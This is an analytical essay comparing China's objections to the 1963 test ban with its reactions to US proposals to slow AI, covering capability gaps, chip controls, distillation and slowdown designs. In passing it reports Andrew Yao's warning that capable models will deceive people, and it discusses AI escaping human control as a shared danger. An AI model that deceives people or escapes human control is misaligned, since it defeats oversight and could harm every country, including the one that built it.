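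They find three main differences between AI and nuclear technology. Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has a limited set of uses, while AI depends heavily on open-source work and gets its value from uses that nobody can list in advance. They also think AI is more like solar power than nuclear power, borrowing a contrast that the environmental campaigner Denis Hayes drew in the 1970s between nuclear power, which needs central control, and solar power, which suits loose, local management.

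The risks differ too. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it lies, which Su and Jia call information asymmetry. With AI they see "shared ignorance", because nobody can foresee what the risks will be or where they will appear. This also affects great-power rivalry. The nuclear powers could compete and still agree to stop others getting the bomb because they knew what they wanted to prevent, but governments have no such agreed limit for AI. The third difference is in regulation. The European Union, the United States, Britain and China have each developed their own mixture of risk grading, audits and supervised trials instead of one central system.

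#### The two errors

Su and Jia call the first mistake the disruptive-technology error. They argue that a sound analogy depends on similar underlying mechanisms. AI and nuclear technology are alike mainly in that each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but that doesn't mean they stand out in the same way.

Su and Jia expect the error to do practical harm. It turns AI into a security issue, and governments tend to keep security research secret and distrust open-source models. It also draws money and attention away from other fields, even though few people foresaw the importance of AI before 2022 and nobody can predict the next breakthrough. And it leads regulators to treat AI as a finished object, like a warhead, when it is usually a component of other products. Su and Jia would regulate the components that allow the technology to spread.

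The second mistake is the Cold War error, which treats the United States and China as a new version of the United States and the Soviet Union. The Cold War powers led two camps that hardly traded with each other, whereas China and the United States depend on each other economically, and other countries now matter more. Cold War methods of control also suited the bomb better than they suit AI, because a bomb needs scarce uranium or plutonium and large plants that others can watch. Su and Jia's example of the error is the American export rules of January 2025, which sought to deny China advanced chips and model weights. They predict that such a blockade will speed up the development of Chinese substitutes, and they cite the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that it cannot work.

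They come closest to the parallel with 1963 when they warn that using the nuclear analogy to design AI regulation could remind people of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited nuclear tests by countries that developed late. Governments might then rush to develop AI before the rules were settled, wasting resources and worsening an arms race.

The scholars cite a different treaty, though the 1963 treaty would fit better because it dealt with tests more directly. They also don't mention that China benefited from testing its first bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date. Most importantly, they fear that other people will see AI limits as a repeat of the injustice and act on that belief, but they don't make that complaint themselves.

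Su and Jia add that people sometimes choose a historical comparison because it supports a policy they already want. They accuse American hawks of using the Cold War this way to win support at home for a hard line on China. A Chinese official who cited the test ban to resist limits on AI would be open to the same charge.

#### What they propose

Su and Jia want scholars to start again from how AI works and to help people live with uncertainty. Researchers do not fully understand why neural networks learn as they do, and nobody can foresee all the uses of the technology, but Su and Jia argue that uncertainty is normal in international affairs and need not mean danger. They ask experts to explain this to the public and to separate near-term risks from talk of superintelligence. They suggest comparing AI to less frightening technologies, such as the internet, biotechnology, electricity and steam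 engines. For regulation, they suggest a comparison with food safety, where standards also vary. They think governments should make decisions openly, involve companies and researchers, adjust rules as they learn, and then try to build a global system from what works.

Their argument about structure is good, and it applies to the comparison with 1963 as much as to any other. Their case for calm is weaker, because if nobody can foresee the risks of AI, that could equally be a reason to go slowly.

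Su and Jia also underrate how concentrated the most advanced work is. According to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), the United States and China together have 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power. Su and Jia themselves note that large language models turned computing power into a bottleneck. If regulators should control the components that let AI spread, advanced chips are an obvious candidate, which is hard to reconcile with their attack on export controls.

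Their conclusion suits a country that is behind in AI and known for its open models, but some Americans have reached it too. Su and Jia list Michael Horowitz, of the University of Pennsylvania, among the scholars who make the nuclear comparison naturally because they have long worked on nuclear questions. Yet in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the nuclear model inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

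### Nuclear arms control as a standard AI fails to meet

The Fudan researchers who answered Anthropic in June 2026 used arms control more narrowly, to argue that a pause on AI would be harder to verify than an arms control agreement and would go out of date sooner. In their paper, the complaint that the nuclear comparison is self-serving comes from an American, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of comparing AI to nuclear weapons to get the government to protect the company's position, while building more AI itself.

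The Economist reports that Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". This may help explain why so few of them cite the test ban. A writer who thinks of AI as something like electricity is more likely to compare a limit on it to a trade barrier than to the test ban.

### AI as a danger to China's nuclear forces

Chinese military writers are concerned more with whether their own missiles would survive an attack than with the history of arms control. World Journal's *中620枚核彈頭難保*, a report from late November 2026, summarises a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. The researchers mainly fear that AI will let American forces find, track and destroy Chinese missiles quickly enough to prevent a counterattack. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences imagined AI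 and other technologies cutting the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than 90 seconds.

China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, partly to make its weapons harder for the United States to locate. Better surveillance could defeat that purpose. Sun Chenghao, who gave the careful reply to Amodei, said these risks weigh heavily in Chinese strategic thinking.

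Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) describes similar worries among Chinese analysts, who fear that AI trained on too little or biased data could misread a crisis, that hackers could deceive it, and that neither side could tell why the other's system had recommended an action. But Yuan reports that they also hope AI will let China "overtake on the curve", a phrase for passing a leader when the road changes direction. That hope gives them a strong reason to dislike a slowdown, whether or not they have 1963 in mind.

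### Jiang Tianjiao's safeguards

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has turned some of these worries into proposals. He made them in September 2026 through a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He wants the US and Chinese governments to promise that AI will never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack the other side's nuclear command systems. He also proposes protecting energy, finance and healthcare systems.

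Many governments say they want "meaningful human control" over AI. Jiang wants China and the United States to agree on what this means, because otherwise both could use the phrase while leaving very different decisions to machines.

He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity on its networks, the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate within minutes. A hotline would let the first government say that the action was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

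Melanie Sisson, the American participant, similarly proposed that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed either set of ideas. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of a hotline because Chinese officials did not answer American calls after the balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days. That is a serious objection to a plan for crises that last minutes, though an agreed procedure for AI incidents might give junior officers permission to answer.

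Jiang's hotline resembles the 1963 link between Washington and Moscow far more than it resembles the test ban. None of his measures would slow the development of frontier AI.

### How outsiders explain Chinese wariness

Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. He traces this to the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century, in which foreign powers used military force or the threat of it to make China open ports, give up territory and exempt foreigners from its courts. He says the memory of these treaties makes officials wary of deals that could slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status.

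This would explain Beijing's reactions to both the 1963 treaty and Amodei, but Zhao's example is the nineteenth century and he does not mention the test ban. The explanation is also very broad. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 even though the United States was far ahead of it in almost every military technology. That treaty recognized China as a nuclear-weapon state, the higher of its two ranks, so perhaps Chinese officials object more to low status in an agreement than to the other side's lead.

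Geopolitechs reports objections from Chinese experts that draw less on history. They are ordinary reasons for caution, most of which an American negotiator would recognise. Some experts fear that joint safety tests would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies, especially if inspectors could look inside the models. Others worry that a bilateral deal would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries, or that Congress or a later president would undo it.

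Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, links Chinese distrust to nuclear arms control in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions in such talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control.

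McGuire does name the 1963 treaty, though for a different reason. He argues that American and Soviet talks produced nothing until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, and that the hotline and the test ban followed within nine months. He says that China never had such an experience and that its leaders therefore lack the same sense of responsibility.

This account is too simple. The Americans and the British had offered much the same ban two months before the Cuban missile crisis, so the fright at most helped to secure agreement on an existing proposal. Chinese leaders also had a nuclear scare in 1969, when fighting on the Soviet border led them to leave Beijing for fear of attack, but it did not make them keen on arms control.

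His remedy is "maximum pressure", which means tightening export controls until the American lead grows from about eight months to 18 or 24, and then negotiating. He argues that Beijing would at that point have a reason to accept limits, because it would want limits on far more powerful American systems in return. He admits that "China would have little leverage in these negotiations". The essay would confirm what the Chinese strategists Zhao describes already suspect.

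### Chinese scientists who favour restraint

Some prominent Chinese scientists want to slow AI down, and at least one has endorsed a nuclear comparison to argue for restraint. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. That May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In July 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. He added that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way yet to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, said at the same event, "If one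 country is not safe, all of us are not safe." The Economist reports that Zeng and Xue called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down.

Zeng and Xue help to lead China's AI safety institute, which was founded in February 2025. Another of its leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng and Xue's roles at the institute give their views some standing but don't make those views government policy. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, has an interest in presenting China as a willing partner.

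Chinese officials have expressed some of the same concerns. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The Economist reports that Chinese diplomats have suggested pausing AI development, though it names none of them. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks such concern is a performance meant to make the Americans look bad. DeepSeek's release of its V4 model in April 2026 gives his view some support, since the model's documents left out safeguards common in American laboratories. But a company's poor safety record is weak evidence about what Zeng or Yao believes.

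Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University criticised Amodei in the *Global Times*, but in April 2025 she had called for China and the United States to rebuild trust so that they could "address the existential risks of AI". The two positions are consistent, because she objected to his measures against Chinese companies and did not say that AI needed no limits.

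## How far the 1963 case matches the AI case

In both 1963 and 2026, the leaders proposed limiting an activity after learning a great deal from it, and the Chinese, who were behind, suspected their motives. It is less clear whether being behind hurts a follower as much in AI as it did with the bomb, and whether the leader needs the follower to sign at all.

### The follower's distance from the leader

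When the three powers signed the treaty, the United States had tested its first bomb eighteen years earlier and China still had none. If China had obeyed the ban, it would have gone without one until it could test underground. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, already have capable models, and a freeze would leave them with roughly what American companies had half a year earlier.

Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into one capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Those data end in December 2025, but most later estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a newer Epoch comparison that puts GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.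 The article forecasts that the lag will reach as much as nine months, because the US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies have made distillation harder.

Two government bodies disagree about whether China is closing the gap with the United States in AI. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The American government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre may have a political agenda and cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed about the same.

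Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the test used. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be unintentionally tuning their models to the public tests. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, suggests adding about two months to any estimate based on release dates, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

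*US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a summary of the *Global Times* experts' remarks by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, mentions a gap of just 2.7 per cent as a reason for American anxiety. Caixin Global (2026) also reports this figure, which comes from Stanford University's AI Index and measures the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models. A small difference in scores can take months to close, so the figure doesn't contradict a lag of several months.

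Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones can vary even on a single index. Scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that comparing it with the nearest American model above or below biases the result. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 on Epoch's index. The first American model above that score came out on 5 March and the best one below it on 5 February, so Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.4 months behind. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on another index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

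Six to seven months is therefore a reasonable central estimate for late 2026, but anything from four to ten is defensible.

### Who writes the rule and whom it binds

Three governments wrote the 1963 treaty without China, and one of them did not recognise the Chinese government. No government has drafted a plan to slow AI, and the United States and China now have a dialogue in which they could draft one together. Amodei's plan is closer to the 1963 case because it would bring in China only at the end, when much of the plan would already be in place.

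The three powers gave up tests they no longer needed much. Under Amodei's plan, American companies would give up time and revenue, but only as much as their lead allows, so they would still expect to finish ahead.

The American government has already restricted its own companies more than Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says Washington used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Washington applies an unpublished framework to American models but exempts Chinese open-weight models from it.

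The 1963 treaty did not bind countries that stayed out of it, and China tested nuclear weapons in the air for sixteen years. A slowdown by American AI companies would not bind Chinese companies either. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as his reason for rejecting a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

### Checking and supplies

The negotiators of 1963 banned the tests that other countries could detect from a distance, so the parties hardly had to trust each other. AI has no obvious equivalent. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that verification against an adversary is nearly impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They note that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this example.) The example shows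 that inspectors could not police how people use a model. But a slowdown would restrict the training of new models, which takes large numbers of chips, and inspectors could count the chips, although they would still miss a better algorithm.

In his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire also doubts that Beijing would make robust commitments on AI safety or keep them. If he is right, an AI slowdown would need better verification than the test ban had, but the verification currently available is worse.

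The denial of supplies looks harsher in the AI case than in the nuclear one. Moscow stopped helping China's bomb programme three years before the treaty, when the Lanzhou enrichment plant was already basically complete. Chinese AI companies still depend on American chips and constantly need new ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

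Washington's controls were fairly loose until the autumn. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the administration had held back from harsher measures against smuggling, and that Beijing avoided the H200 chips Washington was willing to sell so that it could develop its own industry. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that in November the administration issued a rule against overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It was prompted by a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and suspected smuggling and was not part of a slowdown, but it does what Amodei had asked for.

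Unlike in 1963, China can now retaliate. It controls the supply of rare earths that American weapons makers need, and American data centres use many Chinese components.

### Three ways to design a slowdown

Whether an AI slowdown would keep China behind depends on what the slowdown limits. A rule could freeze development on a set date, cap capability, or ban one method.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a six-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 7 points, and a seven-month lag to about 8.

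The example assumes a lag of six and a half months. It also assumes that both countries gain 14 points a year until a rule stops them, that everyone obeys, and that a point means the same at every level of the index. The leader starts at 160, so the follower starts at about 152. The ceiling is 165.

The last row of the table covers a ban on distillation. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that distillation saves Chinese laboratories about six and a half months. Without it, their lag would double to 13 months. The row is based on the assumption that the lag doubles within a year, which is probably too fast.

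| Rule | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 174 | 166 | 8 |
| Freeze on the starting date | 160 | 152 | 8 |
| Ceiling at 165 | 165 | 165 | 0 |
| Ban on distillation | 174 | 159 | 15 |

These numbers are rough. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was only 5 points behind the best model on Epoch's list, Claude Fable 5, and the margins of error of the two scores overlapped slightly. With a lag of nine months, a freeze would lock in a gap of more than 10 points. A lag in months also doesn't convert neatly into a gap in points. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, that would be a gap of less than 5 points, but Epoch found a gap of 8.

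#### The freeze

A freeze leaves the follower as far behind as it would have been with no rule. It loses only the chance to catch up, and people in the Chinese industry disagree about how good that chance is. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the probability of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought catching up in three to five years was realistic. If Lin is right, a freeze would do little harm to China's relative position.

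A freeze on training would let each country keep running its existing models, and the United States has far more computing power than China to run them on. The 1963 treaty similarly did not limit existing nuclear stockpiles.

#### The ceiling

Under the ceiling, the leader stops after about four months, and the follower reaches the same level after about eleven. This is the best design for China, but Americans who want to stay ahead have reason to dislike it. It is also hard to enforce, because outsiders would have to test each country's best models, and some Chinese experts already distrust such testing.

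#### The ban on one method

A ban on distillation is the closest match to the Partial Test Ban Treaty. On paper it would apply equally to everyone, but like the ban on atmospheric tests, it would mainly hurt the country that needs the method to catch up. Amodei wants a crackdown on distillation as a measure against foreign companies, not as a term of an agreement that China would sign.

Other bans would hurt the leader more. A cap on the computing power used to train a model, set at the level Chinese laboratories can reach, would restrict only the Americans, though they might lose less than this suggests. IFP estimates that sixteen times as much computing power should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, giving up half the computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

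### Whether China would slow down anyway

Bessent assumes that China would keep advancing at the same speed if the Americans paused. ChinaTalk argues that it would slow down, because Chinese laboratories benefit from following American ones, like a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can distill American models, copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buy training data and practice environments for much less a few months after American companies paid full price. Some may also steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages, Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind.

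If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk argues that they would probably not eliminate it. It concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without an agreement with China.

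The weak point is the estimate of how much China gains by following, which rests on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments. American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, Chinese laboratories would already have lost most of the benefit, so a slowdown would take much less from them. ChinaTalk doubts that it will last, partly because resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies.

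China's engineers, by contrast, did not need new American tests to build a bomb, and an American halt would not have delayed them. If ChinaTalk is right, an American slowdown in AI could preserve the lead without China's consent, and Beijing would have no treaty to refuse. Beijing would also have a weaker complaint than in 1963, since a company that stops releasing better models deprives competitors only of the chance to copy them.

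*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) supports a deal but argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore argues that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" (presumably choking off China's AI development) and give up the threat in return for a mutual slowdown.

China's nuclear record supports their prediction, since China eventually joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it the higher rank of nuclear-weapon state. Because their condition includes the word "permanently", a ceiling would meet it and a freeze with an end date might, but an open-ended freeze would not.

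It is more doubtful that the threat would work. China did not give up the bomb when Moscow withdrew its help. Washington has more leverage over AI than Moscow had over the bomb, as long as Chinese companies need American chips, but using it would support China's charge that Americans want to hold it back.

Equal rank might not satisfy Beijing either. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a recent conversation there. When the columnist mentioned the nuclear coordination that Washington and Moscow built after the Cuban missile crisis, his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The quip comes from one unnamed person, but it refers to a country that had negotiated as an equal.

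### The four charges of 1963

Beijing could only guess at Kennedy's intentions towards China, whereas Amodei published his. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian quotes Amodei's wish to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. The charge that the aim is to keep China behind is therefore well founded for his measures on chips and distillation, but it does not fit every slowdown proposal. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. The Center for American Progress quotes their reason, which is that they fear AI will develop beyond human control. The American government also wants to keep China behind, but it refuses to slow down.

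The charge about effect is premature, because no agreed slowdown exists. It would be true of an open-ended freeze but not of a ceiling, as the worked example shows. Chip controls, however, already have an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

Whether there is a double standard depends on which rules one compares. American companies face tighter government limits on releasing models in the United States than Chinese companies do, but Chinese companies face limits on buying chips that American companies do not. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the August demand from Chinese state media that its rules bind American companies too. That assessment is too generous, because Washington keeps its framework secret, so Chinese officials cannot check it, and the one audit requirement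 the Center cites is an Illinois state law that does not require audits until 2028.

In 1963 China called the treaty a fraud because it would make people believe they were safer. A plan to slow AI development would deserve the same charge if Washington tightened controls on China to make room for a slowdown that never came. Qian gives a good reason to worry about this. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but when she asked how big, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China will keep them from settling on one, because people who are worried about losing can always find some field in which China seems to be ahead.

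This is a prediction, and Amodei acknowledged to CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. He could answer much of the suspicion by saying how large a lead American companies would need before they began to slow down.

### The case for the parallel and the case against it

The best argument for the parallel is about timing. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* notes that a slowdown confined to American laboratories would be a handicap, while one that also bound China would "freeze the race while the American lead still exists". A leader gains most from stopping the race just before the follower catches up. According to the article, China has reason to expect to catch up, because it is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where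 local opposition blocks or delays data centres. In 1963, too, a ban would have stopped China shortly before its first nuclear test.

Qian disputes the point about electricity. She argues that power cannot make up for the advanced chips and memory China lacks, so a slowdown would not deprive China of an advantage it was about to use. If she is right, the timing is less suspicious than it looks. Either way, Amodei's plan is meant to preserve the American lead and deny China the means of closing it.

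The parallel is weakened by the fact that the 1963 treaty did not stop China from becoming a nuclear power. China tested its bomb on schedule, gained recognition as a nuclear state and faced mainly criticism as a result. The treaty is therefore a poor example of a rule that kept a follower from catching up, whatever its sponsors hoped. The precedent is only partly reassuring for China, however, because chip controls might succeed in holding back its AI development.

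Dodge and Hochberg would reverse the parallel. They argue that arms control on AI would help China catch up, because Americans would obey the rules and China would cheat. They also claim that Beijing strongly prefers such agreements. Its conduct in 2026 does not fit this well, since it answered the most prominent slowdown proposal with complaints and has not agreed to slow down. But they are right that a limit need not serve the leader, because a ceiling would favour the follower even if nobody cheated.

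The most important difference between the cases is who could be harmed. China's leaders believed that a bomb under their control made the country safer, and fallout was the main harm to China that the treaty could prevent. An AI system that escaped human control could harm every country, including the one that built it. The Center for American Progress argues that nationwide chaos caused by such a system could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It thinks the party is probably more worried about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors than about Chinese laboratories, which the party believes it can manage.

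This is an American think tank's guess about what Chinese leaders believe. If it is correct, they have a strong reason to want American companies to slow down and a weaker one to restrain their own. Their reason to restrain Chinese companies would grow as Chinese laboratories built models as capable as the ones that had alarmed the Americans about six months earlier.
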